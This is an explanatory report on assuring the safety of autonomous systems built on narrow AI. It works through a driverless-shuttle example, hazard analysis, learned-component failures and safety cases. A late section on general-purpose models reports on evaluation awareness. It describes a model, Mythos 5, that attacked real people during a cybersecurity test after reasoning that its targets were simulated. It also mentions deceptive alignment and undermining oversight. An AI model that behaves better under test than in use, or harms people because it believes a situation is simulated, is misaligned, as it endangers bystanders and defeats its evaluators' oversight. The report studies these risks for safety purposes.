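# Assuring the Safety and Explainability of Autonomous Systems Built on Narrow AI

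## What has to be shown, and why learned components make it hard

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines an autonomous system as a combination of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones and medical robots. Assurance means justifying, with evidence and argument, a claim that a system is acceptably safe. The makers of flight controls and reactor shutdown systems have practised it for decades, using methods that work well for conventional software but poorly when part of the system is a neural network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 30-person workshop, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

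Narrow AI is AI that its developers built for, or confined to, one specified kind of task. The conditions in which it performs that task can still vary widely. A pedestrian detector, for example, works in streets where a person may be in a wheelchair, in a carnival costume or half hidden by a van. Autonomous systems need not rely on machine learning. Learning plays no central part in eight of the eleven case studies that Farrell and colleagues compare; their hospital triage assistant, for instance, applies rules that clinicians specified. Their underwater inspection vehicle does depend on learning, because it uses neural networks to interpret its sonar. Such a network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

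The calculations from here on use an invented example. A town runs 20 driverless shuttles on a fixed route, each for 4,000 hours a year, for a fleet total of 80,000 hours a year. Their top speed is 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres per second. The brakes take effect half a second after a person comes into view, then slow the shuttle at 3 m/s². At top speed, the shuttle therefore travels 3.5 metres before the brakes take effect and 8.0 metres while braking, a total of 11.5 metres. A camera takes 10 frames a second, and a learned component processes the frames to detect people.

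### The classical chain

Assurance starts from hazards, the situations that could lead to harm. For a drone that inspects underground mines, Farrell and colleagues list flying too close to surfaces, collision and, at worst, fire or explosion. For the shuttle, an obvious hazard is a person on the route less than 11.5 metres ahead. Engineers use the hazards to derive requirements, which describe what the system must achieve, such as stopping the shuttle before it reaches anyone standing in its path. The design and its specifications then divide this task among the parts, giving the detector, the decision software and the brakes each a share of the half-second. The implementation, the actual code and hardware, comes last. Engineers have to repeat the process because remedies create new hazards. Hard braking, for example, protects the person on the road but may throw a standing passenger to the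 floor.

Validation means checking whether a shuttle that met all its requirements would be acceptably safe, and verification means checking whether the system meets them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides verification into three tasks. Engineers must show that the specifications satisfy the requirements ("intent"), that the implementation satisfies the specifications ("correctness"), and that anything in the implementation that no requirement called for does no harm ("innocuity"). For example, a program that needs a few trigonometric functions usually includes a whole mathematical library.

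Verification can in principle be exact, but validation cannot because, as the software engineer Mary Shaw explains in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a written requirement is only a proxy for what people need. Much of that need is tacit, such as expectations nobody thought to mention or expert judgement nobody wrote down. Shaw also gives an example of a gap in the checks. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems. The firm had validated its code in February and, in Shaw's paraphrase of its first analysis, had since released only data. The example is relevant to machine learning because most of a learned component's behaviour comes from data.

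*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures in a way the field still follows. A failure is a departure from correct service, an error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Suppose the shuttle's training images included hardly anyone in a wheelchair. That gap is a fault. An error occurs when a wheelchair user is on the road but missing from the shuttle's internal list of objects. If the shuttle then drives on when it should slow down, it has failed. Many errors don't lead to failure, for example because the person reappears on the list in the next frame.

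Assurance work produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions.

Testing alone provides little assurance that a system is safe. If a system runs for a given number of hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance that it will run for the same number again at about even. A shuttle fleet with a perfect first year would therefore, on that evidence alone, have about an even chance of a perfect second year. No test programme could demonstrate that an airliner meets its target of roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

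Airliners get there because engineers also examine how the design works. Suppose this leaves them 95% confident that the system contains no relevant fault. Such a system will not fail however long it runs, so the tests only need to address the remaining 5% of doubt. On Bloomfield and Rushby's figures, a failure-free run then makes it likely that the system will run without failure for ten times as long again. The shuttles' 80,000 hours would support a prediction about the next 800,000, provided that the route, software and traffic stay much the same. The whole gain comes from prior confidence in the design, which engineers struggle to obtain for a learned component.

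### What a learned component takes away

The first difficulty is specifying what a learned component should do. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, use the example of recognising a pedestrian. People know pedestrians largely from examples, and rules only partly capture the category, which is why developers turned to machine learning for this task. The training set cannot replace the specification, because a specification covers every possible input, perhaps infinitely many, while a training set is a finite sample that may not be representative. Successful training does not count as verification either, because the training procedure fits the model to those same examples.

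Partial specifications are possible. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) turn "identify pedestrians" into the measurable requirement that the box the detector draws be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian. This is useful but does not settle the original question, because somebody must still point out the pedestrian in each test image. Aviation has met the same obstacle. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, warned a 2026 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by the usual flow-down of requirements.

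The design is also unreadable. An engineer can read ordinary code line by line and find the bad logic, but a neural network's logic is encoded in numerical weights, often millions of them. To estimate the effect on assurance, Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply. With a specification but no readable implementation, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but three quarters of the verification methods do not. They scored each condition separately, but a pedestrian detector built on a neural network lacks both a specification and a readable implementation.

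Unreadability would matter less if engineers could safely interpolate between test results. Someone who has tested a brake at 20 and 25 km/h can predict how it will perform at 22, because braking performance changes smoothly with speed. Engineers cannot assume the same of neural networks. *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that modern image classifiers gave inconsistent answers when the picture moved by a single pixel. Newer models still have this problem. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six industry-scale models that convert images into numerical summaries for other software to use, and found them generally not robust to ordinary changes such as brightness, contrast and JPEG compression. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), small shifts or crops changed the answer on 16–17% of images, though the model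 tested was a small general-purpose one that handles both text and pictures.

On video, the effect is flicker. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) reports a test of YOLOv8n, a popular lightweight detector, on a 57-second film of a person walking through scrubland. The detection switched on or off 174 times. The 88 gaps added up to 15.7 seconds, and three of them lasted more than a second. The test was hard because the camera was hand-held and the figure was tiny for most of the film. YOLOv8n was also the baseline that a new system was meant to beat. Still, at top speed the shuttle would travel about 1.2 metres during an average gap of 0.18 seconds, and a one-second gap would add 6.9 metres to its stopping distance of 11.5 metres.

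Flicker contributed to a death in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Arizona struck a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the classification kept changing among vehicle, bicycle, unknown and "other", and the tracking software never established where she was heading. The unstable classifiers were only part of the cause, since the car also had a particularly poor way of combining its sensors. Stability alone would not have been enough for the safety case, which needs accuracy, because a detector can be stable while missing the same pedestrian in every frame.

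Learned components also face distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test them and the data they receive in use. Hodge and colleagues describe how this breaks developers' common assumption that all the data come from one distribution. In the most common form, the inputs change but their correct labels do not. For example, a person looks different to a camera at night but should still be labelled a person. Dirty or vibrating cameras, weather beyond what the designers expected, or a skewed sample of training images can cause this kind of shift. Some unexpected inputs fall outside the operating conditions, which are the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the system was designed. A Chinese road sign is one example for a car meant for Europe. The car may also misread a rare European sign, even though it falls within the operating conditions, because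 the training set held so few examples.

Mahin, Das and colleagues measured the effect in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). They trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving and tested them, without adaptation, on a second dataset of bad weather and darkness. The detectors lost 50–63% of their overall accuracy at night, a score that reflects both missed objects and false reports, and at most 3% in fog. These averages are uncertain because they give each class of object equal weight and the night images contained only 22 trucks. The figures for people are more reliable because they rest on 829 examples. Accuracy for people fell by 35–49% at night and by 9–13% in fog, where better scores on other classes hid the loss. One of the stronger detectors found 55% of the labelled people in the clear test images and 36% in the night images.

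These numbers show that good results in one set of conditions can be very weak evidence of performance in another, and that intuition is a poor guide to which change in conditions will reduce performance. They are not an estimate for a commercial vehicle, because no sensible manufacturer would train on daylight alone. The shuttles average eleven hours of service a day, including some hours of darkness in a northern winter.

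### Trusting the component or guarding it

Engineers have three classical strategies against faults. They can avoid faults by designing carefully and by finding and removing the faults that remain. They can tolerate faults by detecting and correcting an error before it becomes a failure. Or they can manage the failure so that it is safe, as when a faulty train stops and the operator takes it out of service.

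Bloomfield and Rushby argue that avoidance cannot be the main strategy for learned components, because it requires an understanding of the design that nobody has. They acknowledge research that links clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but judge it still some way from what assurance needs. They rely most on tolerance, which requires the system to be able to detect the error. Conventional navigation can easily detect that a drone has left its permitted airspace, but a pedestrian missing from the object list is hard to detect because nothing on the list marks the absence. Managing failure is also an option where the system can reach a safe state. The mine drone can retrace its path and land when it loses its signal, and a shuttle at 25 km/h can stop. An aircraft in mid-flight has no equivalent option, and the strategy does not apply where a single failure would be intolerable.

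Researchers choose different strategies partly because they disagree about how far to trust the learned component. Some try to justify that trust through better data, careful training and independent testing, with an argument for each step, and Hawkins and colleagues have worked out a method for doing this. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such work but say that it does not amount to assurance, because it does not justify a bound on how often the component will fail. They instead trust the component as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are separate components that check it during operation and can override it. If a guard is simple and conventional, the classical chain applies to it, and the safety case can rest on the guard.

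Guarding is weakest at perception, because a guard meant to catch a missed pedestrian must itself detect pedestrians. It can use a learned component, which has the same problem, or something cruder, such as a radar that triggers the brakes for any obstacle, even a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby admit they are torn between the two. They also point out that changing the system's concept can remove the difficulty. A shuttle on its own isolated track, for example, would not need sophisticated perception, though a town that wants shuttles in its streets might not accept this.

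The two approaches overlap in practice. Hawkins and colleagues accept that redundancy from conventional components can reduce the demands on the learned one, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum along which designers choose how much the safety case relies on the learned component's own quality. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is stronger for claims of very low failure rates, since nothing in the evidence on flicker and darkness suggests that a detector could support such a claim alone. Improving the detector is still worthwhile, because the guard has to step in each time the detector misses a person, and passengers will not tolerate an emergency stop every few minutes.

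Standards are still catching up. EUROCAE's *WG 114*, the working group that is writing Europe's aviation standard for machine-learned equipment, has the document in draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026. The order of the work is clear enough without it:

1. Decide whether the AI is narrow enough for these methods to apply.
2. Define the operating conditions, find the hazards and write the requirements.
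3. Design the guards, and prepare for misuse, attack and failure.
4. Verify the system by testing, simulation and, where it is feasible, mathematical proof.
5. Choose explanations for the people who need them, and test whether they help.
6. Write the safety case, submit it to independent judgement and keep it true while the system is in use.

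## How assurance differs between narrow and general-purpose AI

Engineers can carry out more of the classical assurance process for a narrow system than for a general-purpose one. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides that process into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do in it, look for hazards, write safety requirements and validate them. They then specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and assemble the safety case. Any learned component makes specification and verification difficult. The first five steps are also a problem for a large language model, a network trained on text that can answer questions, write programs and do much else. Its developer does not know where customers will use it, so nobody can properly carry out those steps until a customer chooses a use.

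Aviation's record suggests that these five steps matter a great deal. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents of modern aircraft have come from requirements that did not cover the hazards, and none has come from a failure of verification. Their main example is the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow. A general-purpose model therefore reaches its customers without the part of the work where aviation's remaining accidents originate.

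### What a fixed task supplies

When a system has a fixed task, engineers know where to look for hazards. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite with a neural network that detects wildfires and alerts a ground station. The paper identifies two hazards: the emergency services may miss a fire, or they may send crews to a fire that does not exist. Each hazard leads to numerical requirements. The service must place a fire within 200 metres of its true location, report it within three hours of its start, and find 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures. False alerts must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month.

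Developers of general-purpose models have no such starting point, so they run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can perform a dangerous task, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares early versions of the frameworks in which Google DeepMind and OpenAI list the capabilities that worry them. Both lists included cyberattacks, biological threats and models that act autonomously. Google DeepMind also listed the ability to speed up AI research, and OpenAI listed persuasion. McDermid and colleagues point out that a safety engineer would not class these as hazards or failure modes. Nobody can assess the risk from an autonomous model, for example, without knowing whether it is producing pictures of cats or searching for signs of cancer. The nearest equivalent they find is what aircraft engineers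 call a particular risk, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together.

Developers who cannot list every use can still analyse a few, much as nuclear engineers design for the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the safety commitments leading developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul cover only catastrophes, and that the developers did not explain how they selected them. They would add everyday applications, because a minor harm may become intolerable when a model repeats it on a vast scale.

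Once engineers know the hazards, they can set a risk target. McDermid and colleagues give one unsafe failure in a million hours, or fewer, as a possible target for conventional systems. At that rate, the shuttle fleet, which runs 80,000 hours a year, would average one unsafe failure every twelve and a half years. Developers of general-purpose AI use capability thresholds instead. If evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer should add safeguards before releasing it. Unlike a risk target, a capability threshold doesn't limit how often harm may occur.

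In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) try to connect capability thresholds to a numerical risk limit. In their illustrative safety case, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They then argue that the model stays below a set of capability "red lines". Somebody would still have to show that a model below these lines is within the risk limit, and the sketch relies on consultation with experts to decide where the lines belong. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that the sketch would be sufficient for a real model.

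In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the safety integrity level as the closest conventional counterpart to a capability threshold. Engineers derive an integrity level from a risk assessment, and it determines how much a safety function must reduce risk. Industry standards usually define these levels, whereas frontier developers set their own thresholds under voluntary commitments.

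A fixed task also lets engineers define a wrong output. Habli and colleagues give the example of software that learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm, so the developers defined one as a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses and counted how often it occurred. The software recommended such a change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. After the developers added a penalty for large changes and retrained the software, its rate fell to 8%. That was still well above the clinicians' rate, but the definition let the developers measure the remaining gap.

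Nobody has a comparable definition for a general assistant. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the usual standard of correctness for such systems as "I know it when I see it". Developers therefore use red teams, groups of experts who try to provoke bad outputs. The results often measure how much effort this takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests by the AI Security Institute, the government's research body for advanced AI. The time its red team needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. This is progress, but engineers cannot convert hours of an attacker's effort into failures per hour of use. Every system the institute tested also remained vulnerable to some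 kind of bypass.

An AI system is easier to check when its output is bounded. The shuttle's software ultimately produces a speed and a steering angle, and a guard can compare the speed with a limit. A language model can produce any text, so its developers rely on guardrails, which include training against harmful answers, filters on inputs and outputs, and sometimes a second model that reviews the first. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so the second may miss the first model's mistakes.

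The shuttle's testers also know what to sample. They can record the route at every hour of service in every season, and make darkness and rain as common in the test as they are in service. Developers of a general-purpose model have no comparable set of uses to sample before its release, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks meant to resemble real use. A score of 95% on a benchmark predicts a product's failure rate only if the product's users bring a similar mix of tasks.

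### A narrow task in an open world

Narrowness of task and openness of environment vary independently, as these examples show.

| | Controlled environment | Open environment |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed task | A network that sorts parts on an enclosed conveyor belt | A shuttle that drives through a town |
| Many unspecified tasks | A language model that writes and runs programs on an isolated computer | A language model that browses the web, sends messages and makes bookings for the public |

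Engineers can list hazards only for some tasks, and how confident they can be that the list is complete depends on the environment. A shuttle clearly must not hit a person, but nobody can list everything that a person in a street may wear, carry or do. The wildfire detector's two hazards are also clear, but smoke, cloud and terrain vary in too many ways to list.

Engineers make an environment more manageable by restricting the operating conditions, for example by keeping the shuttles off the road in heavy snow. They narrow a task by restricting what the product will accept and what it can produce. The isolated computer in the table limits the damage a wrong program can do, provided that the isolation holds, but it narrows neither the environment nor the task.

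### Assuring the model or assuring its use

Many safety engineers think it is a mistake to try to make AI itself safe. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers who want to prove an AI component is safe have to constrain it, which removes some of the performance they wanted AI for. "Safe use of AI" avoids this trade-off by assigning the safety functions to something other than the AI.

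Winther and Fredriksen give the example of a car in which AI runs the adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings to make driving smoother. Conventional technology handles the two functions they consider critical. A cable under the road keeps the car in its lane, and radar or laser ranging with simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI behaves oddly, the safety functions intervene and the drive is less smooth. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. The AI could even keep learning in service, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works.

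The argument is only as strong as the conventional safety function. A buried cable would suit shuttles on a fixed route, but collision avoidance is harder. A rule that brakes for any object near the kerb would halt the shuttle at every busy bus stop, while one that waits until somebody is in the lane may leave less than the 11.5 metres the shuttle needs to stop. Winther and Fredriksen say they simplified the example, and their approach works best for machinery such as a nuclear reactor, where an independent trip system already exists.

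Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion for a wider range of systems, which they place on a continuum by how much of the system is AI. A self-driving car contains plenty of conventional engineering that can check its learned parts. A logistics system built for one purpose may contain more AI, but engineers can still tell from that purpose which harms to look for and how dependable the system must be. Further along are products that are little more than a wrapper around a language model, and at the far end is a general language model with a prompt and the ability to press buttons on a computer.

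Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as AI makes up more of a system, developers depend more on making the model itself trustworthy. They argue that this is the wrong response because aligning an opaque model (roughly, training it to do what people intend) is intractable, while engineering a system that checks the model from outside is difficult but possible. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of them.

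McDermid and colleagues describe the same divide as one between downstream safety, which analyses a system in its context of use, and upstream safety, which studies a model before anyone has chosen a context. Their background is in downstream safety, and they use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home, the robot may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Analysing a component without its context was already difficult before AI. One of the three researchers advised on an electric car motor that a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone or in several other arrangements. Covering all the arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car.

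They still think upstream researchers and downstream product engineers need each other. Researchers can show how general models tend to go wrong, and engineers can work out what those tendencies would mean in a particular setting. When a driving system moves from France to Germany, for example, the general tendency is distribution shift. The specific questions are whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects the distance at which a camera can read them. Engineers can in turn offer researchers their experience with redundancy and with failures that share a cause.

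This exchange is still mostly a proposal. McDermid and colleagues say that how to translate general tendencies into specific hazards is an open research question. They also expect the work to exceed what current methods can handle, since engineers carry out those methods largely by hand.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have adopted the safety case for models with no single use. In the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free online account can use the model for any purpose. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. Its central argument, called inability, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

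Once a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it is unable to cause harm. The developer must instead argue that safeguards contain the model or that it reliably behaves as intended. Clymer and colleagues add another option, which is to rely on a credible AI adviser's judgment that the model is safe. McDermid and colleagues find this highly questionable because the adviser may have the same flaws as the model.

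Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier safety cases leave out much of what makes a safety case useful in other industries. They object mainly that frontier cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, while a conventional safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. In a frontier case, the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that it is safe. Makers of aero engines also test their products, for example against bird strikes, but they base their claim to safety on years of design decisions that reduced the chance of harm. A frontier case that covered the system's whole life would have to address the choice of training data, the risks of a new architecture before anyone builds it, and the developer's plans for the years after release.

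The treatment of hazards is another weakness. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes, defined as events that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues asked whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. They also found gaps in the reasoning. For example, one case about cyberattacks linked evidence directly to a claim, without an argument explaining why the evidence supported it.

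These departures undermine the reason for using safety cases. Frontier developers and their advisers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and similar industries. But experience in those industries is no reason to trust safety cases that don't follow the same methods.

The objection about timing is partly about scope. Buhl and colleagues used deployment as their main example but noted that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin training, so developers could extend their cases to earlier stages without changing the basic idea. The objection about hazards is harder to meet because a general-purpose model has no single use. Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case for a frontier model, with controls during development, at deployment and after release. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which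 a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Their sketch corrects the timing, but its hazards still come from concerns about the model rather than from analysis of a particular use.

### Why a general model needs its own assessment

Habli and colleagues insist that context is important to safety, but they still want models examined before a customer has chosen a use. Some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, are worrying in any context. Habli and colleagues see no need to label a model with these capabilities safe or unsafe in the abstract. They want high confidence that the model does not behave in these ways, followed by an assessment of the risk once someone has chosen a use.

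Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a general model can do harm by working well, for instance when it gives a malicious user correct instructions for a weapon. A hazard analysis that covers only malfunctions would miss this kind of harm.

Another reason is scale, since the same model may be part of thousands of products. McDermid and colleagues imagine the booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at the same time. A maritime regulator has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with such a risk, so McDermid and colleagues would give it to national AI regulators, which could also advise each sector's regulator.

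These arguments are much weaker for a pedestrian detector, which cannot deceive anyone or help someone build a weapon. The point about scale also applies to narrow AI, though, because a manufacturer that supplied one detector to many vehicle makers would create a shared cause of failure.

The two kinds of model also differ in what a test can show. A detector processes a frame from a test set exactly as it would process the same frame on the road. Distribution shift can still make test results misleading, as it did for the detectors trained only on clear daytime images. Testing on data that match the conditions in which the detector will operate corrects this.

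Matching the data may not be enough for a general-purpose model, because the model may recognise when someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5, was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

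The direction matters because awareness can mislead testers. A model may behave better in a test than in use, or it may do real harm because it mistakes the real world for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident during a cybersecurity evaluation in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the task. When they recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Monitoring models in use may not make up for weaker tests, because the AI Security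 Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Two borderline products

Bloomfield and Rushby note that general-purpose models are now capable enough that companies may choose them over custom-built software for narrow applications. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) mentions conversational assistants in clinics and systems that explain an autonomous car's decisions as it drives. Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn that such models can be more complex than context-specific assurance methods were designed to handle.

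McDermid and colleagues give the example of a language model adapted to plan voyages for autonomous ships. The resulting product is narrow if it accepts only the ship's dimensions, two ports and a weather forecast, and returns only a list of positions and times. Its hazards are then those of any voyage plan, such as running aground, and a conventional program can compare every leg of the route with the charted depth.

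Further training on voyage plans, called fine-tuning, would not by itself make a general-purpose model narrow, because it improves the model at that task without guaranteeing that its other abilities are gone. The surrounding software has to confine the model by offering no way to ask for anything else and rejecting any output that is not a route.

The planner's origin still affects the safety case. A language model can produce a convincing route that contains an invented position. If the shipping company uses the same underlying model to review the plans, the reviewer may overlook the error. Habli and colleagues address this with two linked arguments, one covering the planner's requirements, data and tests, and the other covering the capabilities and guardrails of the underlying model. A company that rents the model from a supplier can write the first argument but needs the supplier's evidence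 for the second. It needs far less of that evidence for a planner that has no connection to the ship's controls, and whose every route passes through a reliable depth check, than for one that steers the ship.

A vision-language-action model, a single network that takes in images and text and produces driving commands, often with a commentary on what the vehicle is doing, is harder to classify as narrow or general-purpose. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) studies one called SimLingo, which drives using only a camera and accepts instructions in ordinary language. Driving is a narrow task, and SimLingo's driving commands are as easy to bound as those of any other vehicle, but the instructions it can receive are unbounded. A passenger may tell the car to reverse when somebody is standing behind it, or to accelerate towards a yellow light.

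Yu and colleagues started with a standard automotive hazard analysis. They listed five functions of the system, including rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they considered what a dangerous instruction could cause. The standard method covers only hazards, so they extended it to record what should happen after a safe instruction. This produced two reusable patterns of argument, one supporting the claim that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and the other supporting the claim that it accepts suitable ones. The second claim is needed because a car that refused every passenger request would satisfy the first.

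The study shows that engineers can still organise a hazard analysis around the task when the input is free text, because every instruction results in one of a limited number of manoeuvres. The safety case applies to a vehicle in CARLA, a driving simulator, so it does not show that SimLingo is safe on a road. It requires the car to accept safe instructions partly to avoid penalty points in the simulator. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately hostile instructions for later work, although these inputs most clearly distinguish SimLingo from an ordinary driving system.

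The designers of a real service could remove much of the difficulty by replacing free text with buttons. A shuttle passenger needs to choose a stop, open the doors and call for help, and buttons can cover all three. Engineers could then test every possible instruction in every driving situation on their list. They would still need to test how the network responds to text and signs that the camera sees, because the designers can't control those.

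### A checklist for calling a system narrow

The checklist applies to the whole product, not to the model inside it. If the answer to any of the first five questions is "no", the developer should restrict the product further or treat it as general-purpose.

1. Can the developer state the task in one sentence, and is the product unable to do anything else?
2. Does something other than training enforce that limit, such as a fixed form for inputs or a filter on outputs?
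3. Can engineers name the harms that a wrong output could cause and set a tolerable rate for each?
4. Would two independent testers nearly always agree on whether an output is wrong?
5. Can a simpler, separate check block the most dangerous outputs?
6. Can testers sample the situations of real use in roughly the right proportions?
7. If a general-purpose model lies underneath, does the safety case include evidence about that model as well?

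The shuttle easily meets the first four conditions. It meets the fifth to the extent that a crude obstacle sensor can stop it in time. It can only partly meet the sixth, because almost any sample will miss the rarest events on the route. That shortfall comes from the open street, and engineers have to address it through the operating conditions, guards and tests. SimLingo fails the second condition as long as its passengers can type whatever they like.

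## Defining the operating conditions, the hazards and the requirements

A town that orders driverless shuttles may want them to carry passengers along a route without hurting anyone. Nobody can test that purpose directly, so engineers have to turn it into requirements. They decide where and when the shuttles may run, work out how the shuttles could cause harm there, settle how much risk is acceptable, and then say what each part must do.

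### Operating conditions that the system can recognise

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless vehicles that work on fixed routes or in defined areas. Under its original text, which the Commission has since amended, the manufacturer sets the operating conditions and the vehicle must be able to recognise them. These include rain and snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, road type and, where relevant, geographical area. The vehicle must check that the conditions are met before it starts to drive itself, respond when one is no longer met, and anticipate when it will leave them. When it reaches their limits, it must stop safely and warn the remote operator, if it has one.

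"Good weather" is useless as an operating condition because no sensor measures it. Each condition needs a measurement and a response. For the shuttle, part of the list might look like this:

| Condition | What the shuttle measures | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| It is on the approved route | Satellite position, checked against mapped kerbs | Stop and call the remote operator |
| It can see far enough | The distance at which its camera picks out lamp posts whose positions are on the map | Slow down, then stop at the next safe place |
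| The road has enough grip | Air temperature, and wheel slip whenever it brakes | Slow down and return to the depot |

The shuttle's 8-metre braking distance depends on grip, which is not on the Commission's non-exhaustive list. On ice that allowed a deceleration of only 1 m/s², the shuttle would need 24 metres to stop.

The duty to anticipate is important because stopping can be dangerous. A shuttle that detects fog only when it is already thick has to stop on a road where the drivers behind can't see it. Engineers therefore set an earlier limit, at which the shuttle slows down while it can still reach a safe place.

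Some conditions cannot be detected by any sensor on the shuttle, such as a carnival day when half the people on the route will be in costume. The operating manual has to make someone at the operating company responsible for knowing the date and withdrawing the service.

A system that cannot detect that it has left its operating conditions usually gives no sign of trouble, because a neural network produces an output for almost any input. In an intensive care example from Hawkins and colleagues, models that predicted which COVID-19 patients would die were highly sensitive to the hospital's criteria for admitting patients to intensive care, which varied with demand and capacity. A model that receives only the patients' test results cannot detect such a change, so the hospital has to watch for it. By contrast, software that reads X-rays can reject images from any machine its developers did not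 approve, provided each image file records which machine took it.

### Finding the hazards

Engineers have several overlapping methods for finding hazards within the operating conditions, and each draws attention to something the others tend to miss.

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s to examine the flows through a plant. A team applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to each flow in turn. In the shuttle, one of these flows is the information about each person's position and movement that the detector sends to the decision software.

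| Guideword | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | A person is missing from the list | The shuttle does not brake |
| More | The list includes a person who is not there | The shuttle brakes hard and a standing passenger falls |
| Late | A position arrives 0.3 seconds late | The shuttle travels another 2.1 metres before it brakes |
| Reverse | A person walking towards the road appears to be walking away | The shuttle keeps its speed |
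| Other than | A person appears on the list as a post | The software expects the object to stay still |

HAZOP is useful because its guidewords force the team to consider dull possibilities. Engineers who only ask how the detector might fail will think of it missing a person, but they may not think of it reporting the reverse direction. But because the team considers one deviation at a time, it may overlook harm that occurs only when two deviations combine.

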